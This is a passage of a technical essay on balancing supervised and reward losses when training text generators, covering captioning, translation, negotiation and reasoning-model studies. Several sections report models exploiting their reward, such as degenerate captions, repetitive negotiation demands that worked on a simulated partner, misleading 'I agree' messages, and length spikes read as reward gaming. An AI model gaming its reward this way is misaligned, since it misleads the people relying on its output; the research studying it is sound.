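ln[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

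The combined model therefore loses at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, compared with the excellent one. Two ordinary models can differ by thousands of nats on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so a model that generates noise 99 per cent of the time could still rank near the top on likelihood. Conversely, a program that stores training images and reproduces them with imperceptible changes has excellent samples but a very poor likelihood on new images.

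Sentences are much shorter than images in this sense, so the supervised loss is more informative for them. However, because the loss is averaged over tokens, it becomes less sensitive to a single serious fault as the text gets longer. A fault that adds 4.61 nats to the total loss raises perplexity by about 26 per cent in a 20-token caption, but by less than 1 per cent in a 500-token article.

The same paper suggests another reason why the fault stays hidden. The combined model is good at completing a partial real image because the noise model would almost never have produced the part it was given, so the good model determines the rest. Supervised training tests a text generator similarly, by asking it to predict the next token after a prefix that a person wrote. A few human words are enough to rule out the broken texts, which begin differently. Nearly the whole penalty therefore comes from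 the few positions where human and broken texts diverge, and the model can predict every other token as well as before. This may be why Hosking and Riedel's question writer became less fluent while its loss on human questions improved slightly.

Language models that have had no reward training appear to have the same weakness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, argue that plain sampling from such models often produces incoherent passages because maximum likelihood only weakly discourages texts that no person would write. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 web texts, once with the supervised loss and once with an objective that gives extra weight to human tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The second objective gave slightly worse perplexity on human text (22.8, compared with 22.0), but its samples were closer to human writing in diversity and coherence,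 according to the researchers' automatic scores. A developer therefore cannot tell from a small rise in perplexity alone whether the generated text has become better or worse.

### Where real training departs from the ideal case

The derivation explains why a weight can be safe up to some point and harmful beyond it, but it does not give the threshold for a real system. In the captioning experiments described in the next section, fluency does drop abruptly as the weight rises.

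Results with one weight show how far off the ideal calculation can be. Paulus and colleagues used a λ of 624, and their summaries were more readable than those of the supervised model. Bosselut and colleagues copied that setting for recipes, with the same ROUGE-L reward, and found that fluency was low. Most of their better runs used a γ of 0.97, which is a λ of about 32. In the ideal case, a λ of 624 would allow any unnatural text whose reward is more than 1/624, or about 0.0016, above that of the human texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. News summarisation must have had plenty of such texts, so the training run of Paulus and colleagues probably ended long before it reached the optimum.

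Early stopping is one departure from the ideal case. Developers usually keep the copy of the model that does best on held-out data, so the reward may never have its full effect. A longer run with the same λ can therefore damage a model that seemed fine at first.

Another reason is that a network cannot set the probability of each text separately. It uses the same weights for every input, so a change that helps with one sentence affects thousands of others. This can protect fluency, because the grammar a model learns from one human sentence also applies to the rest, but it can also spread damage. If ending a caption after "with a" raises the reward for many images, the updates add up to a general tendency to stop there, even for images where this does not raise the reward.

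The effective λ also depends on whether a program sums or averages each loss over the tokens. Both losses in the derivation sum log-probabilities over all the tokens of a text. If a program instead averages the supervised loss but sums the reward loss, the effective λ for a 20-token sentence is 20 times the value in the configuration file.

The recipe experiment produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. When Bosselut and colleagues trained on BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts matching sequences of up to four words, and left out the supervised loss, BLEU-4 on the test recipes fell from 4.74 to 1.38. With a λ of 99, it rose to 5.42. A blind spot in the reward cannot explain the fall, because the optimum for the reward alone should at least have a high reward.

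Sampling is a likely explanation. The reward loss learns only from texts that the model produces, and Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization* that a model that predicts poorly produces few samples with high rewards. Four-word matches are rare in a generated recipe even when the model works well. They become rarer once its wording begins to deteriorate, and the reward then no longer indicates how to recover. If this is right, the supervised loss both rules out bad texts and keeps the samples good enough for the reward to be informative.

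### The rival account: sharpening

If reward training depends heavily on what the model already samples, the reward may matter less than it seems. Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that policy gradients mostly make a model more confident in its existing preferences. They called this the peakiness effect, which later writers usually call sharpening.

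A first simulation modeled the choice of a single token, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the others among the ten most likely earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Even with these noise-free rewards and a high learning rate, the correct token became the most likely one within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million updates. In the real translation model, the correct token was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

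Then they trained the translation model itself. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 with a reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad.

A constant reward carries no information, but it can still change a model that trains without a baseline. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Four samples out of five pick the likelier token and raise its probability. The fifth picks the other token and lowers the likelier one's probability, with an update four times as strong, so the updates cancel on average. Most updates still make the model more confident, and once it is nearly certain, most updates are tiny, so it tends to stay nearly certain. A short training run therefore typically makes the model more confident. This can improve translation scores, because the likeliest words are usually good ones.

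In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with experiments in which the model had more to learn. They took a model trained on one collection of translations and used rewards to adapt it to another, without training it on the second collection's human translations.

| Training on the new collection | BLEU | Rise in the top token's probability |
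|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, with baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 27.08 | 104% |

The constant reward sharpened the model most but did not improve it. With a lower learning rate, the constant reward improved the model by only 0.09. Sharpening alone therefore cannot account for the gains from the real reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

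The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer applied rewards on data the model had already trained on, even their best method gained only about half a BLEU point, close to the 0.42 that Choshen and colleagues had measured. When a model has little left to learn, most of the change comes from side effects of the algorithm, and an uninformative reward can look as good as a real one. The one remaining disagreement is over subtracting a baseline, which stopped the model from learning at all in the earlier experiments but nearly doubled the gain in the later ones.

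Some of the original group later identified vocabulary size as an obstacle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) used shorter word pieces to cut the output vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000. The average gain from reward training over four language pairs rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, and correct tokens moved up from much lower ranks than before. The small vocabulary was still worse overall because it weakened the supervised model by more than the reward could make up. But the result suggests that unlikely tokens are hard to promote largely because the model seldom samples them, and a developer can change how often it does.

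Researchers are now having a similar argument about reasoning models. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sharpening as commonly observed in them. Verma tested a model on 30 mathematics problems and found that reward training improved its success on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the untrained version solved more of the problems when both had 64 attempts. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examines problems where the original model's most likely answer was wrong but it sometimes gave the right one. Pure sharpening should have made the wrong answer even more likely, but probability moved selectively to correct answers. These studies measure which answers a model gives, not how well it writes, so they bear on fluency only indirectly.

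The two accounts explain different fluency problems. Sharpening can explain a loss of variety, in which a model settles on one of several natural texts with equal rewards. The threshold cannot explain this, because in the ideal case above those texts keep the proportions they have in human writing. Sharpening may also contribute to loops, because sampling from a very confident model is close to greedy decoding, which often produces repetition.

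Sarto and colleagues saw different faults in one captioner when they changed the reward, and the faults followed what each reward failed to penalise. Sharpening, which makes a model more confident in its most probable wording, does not by itself explain why the faults depend on the reward. It also does not fit the broken captions that Guo and colleagues found, because it should not produce endings that were absent before reward training.

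To find out which process is at work, a developer can repeat the reward phase with a constant reward and no baseline, the control used in the translation studies. Any faults that also appear in this run cannot come from the content of the reward, so a better reward will not remove them. If a fault appears only with the real reward, this suggests that the reward fails to measure some aspect of quality, or that λ is too high for a reward with that omission.

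## Choosing the weight of each loss

Published values of λ differ by a factor of more than 250. Google's 2016 translation system multiplied its supervised loss by 0.017 and its reward loss by 1, which makes λ about 59. For news summaries, Paulus and colleagues used about 624. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got their best translations with a supervised share of 0.3, or a λ of about 2.3. (The Google paper also has a first author named Wu, but the two studies are separate.)

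### Why the published numbers are not comparable

The two translation systems' weights differ mostly because their rewards are on different scales. The Google team used scores between 0 and 1, as did Paulus and colleagues. Wu and colleagues multiplied each BLEU score by the length of the human translation, which made the reward for a 25-token sentence 25 times as large. For a sentence of that length, their λ of 2.3 is equivalent to about 58 with rewards between 0 and 1, almost the same as Google's.

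The baseline matters too. The Google team and Paulus and colleagues both subtracted a baseline from the reward. Wu and colleagues left it out of their final recipe because a learned baseline had made almost no difference to their results. Without a baseline, a 25-token translation with a BLEU score of 0.30 has a weight of 7.5 in the update. If the typical score is 0.25, only 1.25 of that weight reflects better quality, and the rest only adds noise.

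The table below estimates how strongly each reward affects the probability of a sampled token, compared with the effect of the supervised loss on a human-written token of the same probability. The estimates assume that a sample's score typically differs from the average by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a translation has 25 tokens.

| System | λ | Typical gap in reward | λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
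| Google translation, 2016 | 59 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| News summaries, 2017 | 624 | 0.05 | 31 |
| Translation study, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.25 | 2.9 |

Summing one loss over tokens while averaging the other can distort the comparison even more. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training reasoning models that gives whichever loss is in use a weight of 1. Its equations sum the reward loss over the tokens of each sampled solution but average the supervised loss over the tokens of the demonstration. If the code follows the equations, each token in a 4,000-token demonstration has a weight of 1/4,000, while each token in one of eight sampled solutions has a weight of about 1/8, or about 500 times as much.

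A developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing gradients instead of weights. The developer computes the gradient of each loss separately on the same data, measures the length of each, and multiplies the reward gradient's length by λ. The reward gradient from a single batch is mostly noise, so it is better to average the gradients over several dozen batches before measuring their lengths.

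Comparing the lengths of the two weighted gradients is only useful if the developer repeats it during training. Just after supervised training, the average supervised gradient is close to zero, so almost any reward will dominate at first. As the model moves away from human wording, the supervised gradient grows and pulls it back. The two weighted gradients cancel where the mixed loss is lowest, so their lengths are equal there for any λ. If the weighted reward gradient is still much longer late in a run, the model has not reached that balance, and further training is likely to move it further from human text.

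### A sweep in translation

Wu and colleagues started from well-trained translation models for three tasks and tried giving the supervised loss a share of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the total weight. A share of 0 is reward-only training, and the others correspond to λ values of 9, 2.3, 1, 0.43 and 0.11. They ran each setting at least five times and averaged the BLEU scores.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
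|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward only | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Both, λ = 2.3 | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Wu and colleagues got the best BLEU score with a λ of 2.3, and a larger supervised share did not raise it further. They measured only BLEU, so the best λ for fluency could be different.

These results bear on an objection that Pang and He raised in their 2021 paper introducing the training method GOLD. They argued that mixing in the supervised loss pulls the model back towards imitation, so that the reward brings only marginal gains. GOLD trains on human texts instead of the model's own samples, and gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

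The translation gains are marginal, at less than one BLEU point. Adding the supervised loss to reward-only training raised them from 0.21 to 0.46 points for English–German and from 0.43 to 0.75 for Chinese–English, so the supervised loss cannot have kept them small.

The objection is stronger in summarisation. The mixed model of Paulus and colleagues kept only 55 per cent of the reward-only model's gain in ROUGE-1, and 39 per cent of its gain in ROUGE-L. However, people found the reward-only model's summaries much less readable, so part of the lost gain had no value to a reader. In the sentiment-rewriting experiment described earlier, the mixed model kept most of the improvement in sentiment and lost no fluency. A supervised loss therefore reduces the reward less when a model can earn more of that reward with natural sentences.

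### Captions that single out an image

The most informative experiment on weights comes from image captioning. Captioning models tend to give many different photographs the same generic caption, such as "a large airplane is flying in the sky". In *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, Luo, Price and colleagues (2018) wanted captions that let a reader tell an image from similar ones.

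They trained a matching network, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and then froze it. During reward training, the captioner was penalized if its caption fitted another image in the batch nearly as well as its own, or if another caption fitted its image nearly as well. The penalty for each comparison was zero if the correct pair scored at least 0.2 higher on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. The baseline was the penalty for the caption produced by greedy decoding.

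Luo and colleagues combined this reward with the supervised loss and found the weight λ hard to set. With a small λ, training seemed to be stuck in a local minimum, while increasing λ "would abruptly make output less fluent". The threshold formula in the previous section predicts such a sudden change when an unnatural text scores higher than every human one. The result only weakly confirms the formula, because the researchers judged fluency by their own impression and do not report the λ at which it fell.

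The researchers report results for a λ of 100. With a captioner that attends to separate parts of the image, the matching network picked the right image from a pair 82.6 per cent of the time, up from 72.4 per cent after supervised training alone. The change helped people much less. The researchers showed 300 pairs of similar images to five workers each and asked which image the caption described. At least four of the five chose correctly for 55.6 per cent of the pairs, up from 54.6 per cent. All five chose correctly for 21.7 per cent, down from 28.1 per cent, and CIDEr fell from 110.8 to 104.5.

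A second matching network, not used in training, did as well with the new captions as the first network did, so the captioner had not merely exploited the quirks of one network. Both networks could probably use cues that did not help people.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the supervised loss with CIDEr. Each sampled caption received a single reward, its CIDEr score minus the weighted matching penalty. The weight balances one reward against another, so it is not a λ. Without a supervised loss, λ is infinite in every row below except the first. "Human accuracy" is the share of pairs that at least four of five workers got right.

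| Training | Matching network's accuracy | Human accuracy | CIDEr | Different captions for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.4% | 54.6% | 110.8 | 2,982 |
| CIDEr, weight 0 | 71.1% | 51.3% | 113.3 | 2,640 |
| CIDEr, weight 1 | 75.7% | 53.2% | 114.1 | 3,235 |
| CIDEr, weight 5 | 81.0% | 60.9% | 110.3 | 4,089 |
| CIDEr, weight 10 | 83.7% | 65.1% | 105.5 | 4,471 |

Both people and the matching network now gained. For a photograph of a plane at dusk, the model trained on CIDEr alone wrote "a plane is flying in the sky". With a weight of 1, the caption became "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset", which is more specific and still reads well. With a weight of 10, it began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". The sunset presumably distinguished this image from the similar one, and the matching penalty did not discourage repetition.

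Other captions at that weight have the same fault, such as "a blue and blue airplane", or break off, as in "a dirty bathroom with a toilet and a dirty". Yet the average CIDEr score fell by only 7 per cent between weights 0 and 10, which barely reflects how bad some of the captions had become.

CIDEr may have worked better than the supervised loss because it scores the model's own captions rather than human ones. With CIDEr in the reward, a sample that strays from human wording usually scores lower, and the next update makes it less likely. But training with CIDEr can still produce unfinished captions. Even with a weight of 0, one caption ended "with a toilet and sink in the", the kind of fragment that Guo and colleagues found in nearly half the captions of their CIDEr-trained models.

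### The same trade-off in later work

Vered, Oren and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Image Captioning*, worked on the same problem with the same image collection and also balanced a matching loss against CIDEr. They gave the matching loss a share of between 0.0005 and 0.01, at least a hundred times less than the weights in the table above, so a weight copied from one project would not have suited the other. They explain that the two parts of their loss "have different scales". Their matching loss used a margin of 1 instead of 0.2, and its gradient passed directly through the matching network instead of through a sampled reward.

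Vered and colleagues trained a model at each of six weights and plotted the trade-off. With the method of Luo and colleagues, changing the weight so that the CIDEr score fell from 120 to 113 raised the share of images that the matching network ranked in its top ten from 55.8 to 74.6 per cent. Vered and colleagues' own method, which trained the captioner and the matching network together, reached 86.3 per cent at a CIDEr score of 120, so a better training method can help more than any choice of weight.

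People also compared captions from models whose matching scores were about equal. Relative to a reference method, naturalness was 20 per cent higher for the paper's best model and 9 per cent lower for the older one. But when people used the captions to choose between two similar images, they picked the right one 75 per cent of the time with the best model and 72 per cent with the older method. That gain is much smaller than the gain in the automatic score, possibly because a matching network trained alongside the captioner can learn conventions that people do not share.

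In *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on people's choices between pairs of arguments and used it to reward GPT-2 for persuasive writing. Fluency suffered when the reward's share of the loss was too small as well as when it was too large, and they capped the share to prevent the second problem. Below the cap, the share varied between training examples. When the classifier clearly preferred the better of the two human arguments, the model mostly imitated that argument, and when the preference was weak, the reward counted for more.

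With a cap of 0.1, which keeps λ below about 0.11, the model produced loops such as "Internet Explorer (IE) is far inferior to Internet Explorer (IE)". Moorjani and colleagues saw the same fault after supervised fine-tuning alone. A cap of 0.5, which keeps λ at or below 1, prevented the loops. When they instead fixed the share of the classifier-based loss at 0.9 (a λ of 9), the model wrote that schools should teach physical education "because it's a good thing". With a fixed share of 0.1, it gave actual reasons, such as the good habits that children develop. The short answer is grammatical, so in this example the heavy weight made the text less informative but not less fluent.

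The two comparisons disagree about whether a small weight is safe, and both rely on a handful of examples without human ratings. But they suggest that the supervised model itself can cause repetition, and that a moderate reward may reduce it.

### Large language models

The best-known large model with a mixed loss is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions. Its reward came from a preference model, and a reference-model penalty was already in place when the team added gradients from the original pretraining text. They multiplied the pretraining loss by 27.8, so λ was only about 0.036. Reward training had lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation, and the team added the pretraining gradients to recover those scores, not to repair the model's prose.

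More recent methods adjust the weight while the model trains. The simplest is Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), by Lv and colleagues. For each mathematics question, the model writes eight solutions and a program checks the answers. If the share of correct solutions is at or below a threshold, the model trains on a worked demonstration with the supervised loss. Otherwise it trains on its own solutions with the reward loss. λ is therefore either zero or infinite for each question.

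Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open model for mathematics, did best with a threshold of zero, meaning it imitated a demonstration only after failing all eight attempts. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 41.9 with this threshold, 38.7 when it also imitated after one success in eight, and 39.0 when it also did so after two. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HPT averaged 52.7, compared with 46.5 for supervised training followed by reward training and 43.1 for reward training alone. Imitation dominated the early steps and shrank to a small share as the model improved. These gains are much larger than those in translation, so the complaint that mixing brings only marginal improvement doesn't hold for this kind of task.

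HPT's rule can miss a decline in fluency because it applies the supervised loss only where the model gets answers wrong. A solution with a correct answer and garbled working counts as a success. Once successes on a question exceed the threshold, the model no longer gets a human-readable example to imitate for that question, even if its wording has deteriorated.

CHORD, another method from 2025, changes the overall weight on a schedule. It also weights each token in the demonstration by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This weight is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

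This makes training more stable, but it weakens the protection that a supervised loss normally gives. Under the ordinary loss, the push on a token's raw score is 1 − p, so it becomes stronger as a human word becomes less likely. CHORD multiplies that push by p(1 − p):

| Model's probability for the human token | Ordinary push | Push with CHORD's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
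| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |

If reward training has made a natural word very unlikely, the weighted loss pushes its probability back up with about a hundredth of the usual force. The loss would resist an early, mild drift more than a severe one.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, keep CHORD's token weights but replace its schedule with a calculation. They treat both gradients as noisy measurements and look for the mix that comes closest, on average, to a target gradient. Let m be the supervised share, so that λ = (1 − m)/m, and let a be the share that the developer would choose if there were no noise. D is the squared distance between the two noise-free gradients, and N_sup and N_rew are the amounts of noise in each. The expected squared error is

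(m − a)² · D + m² · N_sup + (1 − m)² · N_rew

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = (a · D + N_rew) / (D + N_sup + N_rew)

Suppose a is 0.5 and D and N_sup are both 1. If the reward gradient is very noisy, with N_rew at 4, then m is 4.5/6 = 0.75 and λ is 0.33. If N_rew falls to 0.5, m falls to 1/2.5 = 0.4 and λ rises to 1.5, so the model imitates less.

Measuring these quantities exactly at every step would take a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues estimate them from numbers that training already produces, such as how much the solutions' normalised advantages (their rewards relative to other solutions to the same question, after rescaling) vary within a batch. They smooth the result, average it with a preset schedule and limit how far it can move in one step. In their main run, m fell from about 0.85 to 0.15, so λ rose from about 0.18 to 5.7. On a set of competition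 mathematics problems, the full method scored 67.2 per cent, compared with 63.4 for HPT and 62.5 for CHORD. The method scored 65.8 without CHORD's token weights.

When neither gradient has any noise, the formula returns a. It therefore corrects for noise but cannot be used to decide how much natural wording should matter, because that preference is one of its inputs. In practice, Hu and colleagues adjust a automatically when the model's KL divergence from its reference grows too large. This limits drift in general but does not distinguish garbled text from a harmless change of style.

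None of these comparisons includes a test of fluency. Lv and colleagues report accuracy, length and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. Hu and colleagues report the same three measures and KL drift. Under their method, solutions stayed at about 1,600 to 2,000 tokens, while two fixed schedules produced spikes of 2,500 to 3,000. Hu and colleagues interpret the spikes as a sign that the model was gaming the reward. Length is a useful warning, but a solution of normal length can still be unreadable. There is good evidence that adaptive weights improve mathematical performance, but whether they also preserve fluency is unknown.

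### A procedure for choosing λ

Weights do not carry over between projects, so each project needs its own sweep. The numbers from Luo and colleagues can illustrate the steps, which are the same for λ even though their weight balances the matching penalty against CIDEr instead of a supervised loss.

1. Express both losses in the same way, either as sums over tokens or as averages, and record the scale of the reward and the baseline. Then compare the lengths of the two gradients to find a starting range. In the captioning experiment, CIDEr was around 1.1 in its raw units, while the matching penalty used a margin of only 0.2, so a weight of 1 was a cautious place to begin.

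2. Train at widely spaced weights, and include zero. The captioning weights were 0, 1, 5 and 10. All runs should start from the same supervised model and last equally long.

3. Decide on the lowest acceptable fluency before looking at the rewards. This should be a human rating or a count of faults, compared with the supervised model. The captioning study has neither, so CIDEr must stand in for them here. If the limit is one point below the supervised model's 110.8, weights of 0, 1 and 5 pass and a weight of 10 fails.

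4. Compare the remaining settings on a measure that played no part in training. Human accuracy was 51.3, 53.2 and 60.9 per cent for weights of 0, 1 and 5. With 300 image pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the first two are indistinguishable, while the third is probably a real improvement.

5. Work out what each further increase costs. Going from 1 to 5 gained 7.7 points of human accuracy and lost 3.8 points of CIDEr, or about 2 points gained for each point lost. Going from 5 to 10 gained only 0.9 for each point lost. The next runs should therefore use weights such as 2, 3 and 4, which may keep much of the gain at a lower cost. Because fluency can fall suddenly, the final choice should be well below the first weight that fails.

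6. Have people rate the finalists, and read their highest-scoring outputs. This matters particularly here because CIDEr was part of the reward and can favour unfinished captions. If raters find too many faults at 5, the developer should go down to the highest weight that they accept. Luo and colleagues themselves considered 1 the best compromise. On a separate test of 1,000 image pairs, that weight raised human accuracy from 56.0 to 61.7 per cent compared with CIDEr alone, and CIDEr also rose slightly, from 126.0 to 127.7.

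## Alternating supervised and reward updates

A developer can make some updates on the supervised loss alone and others on the reward loss alone, instead of adding the two losses together. The developer has to choose how many updates of each kind to make, which kind comes first, and which texts the supervised updates imitate.

The ratio of updates is λ in another form, as long as the updates are small. Suppose each cycle consists of A reward updates with a learning rate of η_rew and B supervised updates with a learning rate of η_sup, where the learning rate is the factor that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. If the gradients hardly change within a cycle, the weights move by

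− A · η_rew · ∇L_rew − B · η_sup · ∇L_sup

An update on the mixed loss goes in the same direction as A reward updates and B supervised updates combined if λ = (A · η_rew) / (B · η_sup). At equal learning rates, ten reward updates per supervised update therefore correspond to λ = 10.

This equivalence does not hold when the phases are long, because thousands of reward updates may considerably change how the model writes before the next supervised update.

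### Handing over a sentence from its end

MIXER, the 2015 method of Ranzato and colleagues, gradually replaces supervised training with reward training within each sentence, a few words at a time, starting from the end. One of their tasks was to turn the first sentence of a news article into a headline of up to 15 words. The best schedule they found for this task was as follows.

1. Train on the supervised loss alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
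2. For the next 5 epochs, apply the supervised loss to the first 13 words of each headline and let the model write the last two itself. The reward for those two words is the ROUGE-2 score of the whole headline, the share of the human headline's word pairs that it contains.
3. Move the boundary back by two words, so that the model writes the last four, and train for another 5 epochs.
4. Repeat until the reward trains practically the whole headline.

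Starting reward training at the end of the text keeps the search small. With a vocabulary of 6,828 words, there are about 47 million ways to choose the last two words, but about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose all fifteen. The human-written beginning also keeps early samples close to sensible text. When Ranzato and colleagues combined the supervised and reward losses without gradually shifting from one to the other, an untrained network failed to learn.

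MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on headlines from 13.0 to 16.2 and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. But by the end of training it no longer uses the supervised loss, so that loss prepares the model for the reward without constraining it afterwards. Training the headline model on ROUGE-2 also lowered its BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8. Ranzato and colleagues did not collect fluency ratings. Their sample headlines are mostly readable, though not always accurate. One article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy "if it does not take radical extra measures", but the headline stated the condition as a fact, beginning "greece does not take radical measures".

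### Four reward updates for each supervised one

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, continued supervised updates throughout the reward phase. Their models bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side privately values the items at 10 points in total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The models first learned from 5,808 dialogues between people. In the reward phase, a learning model negotiated with a frozen copy of the supervised model and was rewarded with the points it scored.

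The partner was frozen because updating both models had made them diverge from human language. Two models trained together can converge on any code that works for both, but a frozen partner probably responds well only to messages that resemble the English it was trained on.

Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. They used a learning rate of 0.5 for the supervised update and 0.1 for the reward updates, and capped the length of both gradients at 1. The single supervised update could therefore move the weights by up to about 0.5, more than the four reward updates combined, which could move them by about 0.4 at most.

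| Training | Perplexity on human messages | Score against the supervised model | Score against people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.47 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Alternating | 5.86 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |

Despite the gain against the supervised model, the model's average score against people fell, and people more often ended the negotiation without a deal, even though this earned them nothing. The reward-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand in every message, which worked better on the simulated partner than on a person.

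Perplexity on human messages rose by 7 per cent, but Lewis and colleagues caution that this may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language. A model that has learned to refuse low offers will assign lower probability to messages from people who accept them, however well it writes. Their ranking test supports this reading. For each message a person actually wrote, they used the model's probabilities to rank it among the 2,083 human messages in the test set. The average rank was 521.8 for the supervised model and 517.6 after alternating training, a very slight improvement.

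A different problem appeared when the reward-trained model was combined with a planning step that simulates the rest of the conversation. The model often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually come at the end, and the other side rarely keeps bargaining after them. A grammar test would miss this language drift, because the model's sentences were grammatical even though "I agree" no longer meant agreement.

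Lewis and colleagues report no run without the supervised updates, so their experiment does not show how much fluency those updates saved.

### What the supervised updates can cost

Later work on the same bargaining task found that supervised updates can preserve bad habits as well as good language. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) had their models exchange coded moves, such as an offer or a refusal, instead of sentences, so their results concern strategy and not fluency. They deliberately trained on a low-variety subset of the human dialogues, in which people agreed too readily.

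Reward training alone produced a model that kept repeating the same unfair offer. Adding regular supervised updates kept the model closest to its starting point, but it still agreed too readily. In one negotiation, a person proposed taking every item and the model accepted, so the person scored 10 and the model 0. Kwon and colleagues varied how often the supervised updates occurred, from after every negotiation to a single round after 4,085 negotiations. No frequency combined strong bargaining with fair deals as well as their own method, which kept retraining the model's negotiating partner on an expert model's replies to unfamiliar moves.

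Another way to avoid this problem is to keep the reward from changing the wording. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) splits the model in two. One part chooses a code that represents the effect a message should have on the negotiation, and the other turns the code into a sentence. The reward updates only the part that chooses the code. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) follows the same principle with other kinds of code. Both papers report higher rewards without a breakdown in the language. Because the part that writes sentences is frozen during reward updates, it cannot learn to write fragments, but the model can still choose a code that does not suit the conversation.

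Zhao and colleagues describe alternation as the common remedy for models whose rewards act directly on words, and they propose a way to compare such runs. At regular intervals during training, they record the model's perplexity on human text and its reward. For any limit on perplexity, they then plot the best reward among the saved models that stay within it. With the figures of Lewis and colleagues, a limit of 5.5 allows only the supervised model, which scores 5.4, while a limit of 6 also allows the alternating model, which scores 7.1. The curve shows developers how much reward they gain for each further loss of human-likeness, subject to the caution about strategy.

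### Human examples first, and then again

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, directly compared different orders and schedules for combining supervised updates on human examples with updates from a game that two models play together. They call any such combination supervised self-play. In one game, a speaker uses an artificial language to describe an object with six properties, and a listener has to reconstruct the object. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph in English, and the listener picks it out from ten. The researchers tested the listener on messages in the target language, so their results are about understanding a language more than writing it.

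A fixed number of human examples helped most when models trained on all of them before any self-play. Models that start with self-play have to invent a language and may never succeed. If the speaker's messages mean nothing, the listener does best to ignore them, and then the speaker gains nothing by changing them. Any language that does emerge usually looks nothing like the human one.

Supervised training does not fully repair a language that models have already invented. Lowe and colleagues showed why with a game that had ten words for ten values of a single property, and human examples for only some of the words. When the models learned the human examples first, self-play gave the remaining words sensible meanings, because the pair could win only if different values had different words. When self-play came first, the models invented a complete code of their own. Training on the human examples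 then corrected only the words they covered, so two words could end up with the same meaning and the code no longer worked.

In the photograph game, however, a single supervised phase followed by self-play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the human examples. Each block of self-play usually lowered performance in the target language, and the next supervised block raised it above its earlier level. Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a regulariser that rules out some of the many languages consistent with the human examples.

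The exact schedule mattered less. Fixed blocks, a random choice at every update, and versions that froze the speaker for part or all of the later training gave similar results. Freezing helped slightly, but the researchers doubt that the same ranking would hold elsewhere. Because of the zigzag, a developer who alternates in blocks should save and test the model after a supervised block. A copy saved just before one may make the training method look much worse than it is.

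### Imitating a reward-trained copy

The supervised updates don't have to use human texts. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which a model imitates a reward-trained copy of itself. The term "iterated learning" comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the previous one, and the "seed" is a model already trained on human text. Each round has five steps.

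1. Copy the current model. The original is called the student and the copy the teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task alone.
3. Give the teacher a set of inputs and record its greedy outputs.
4. Train the student briefly on those outputs with the supervised loss.
5. Discard the teacher and begin the next round with the updated student.

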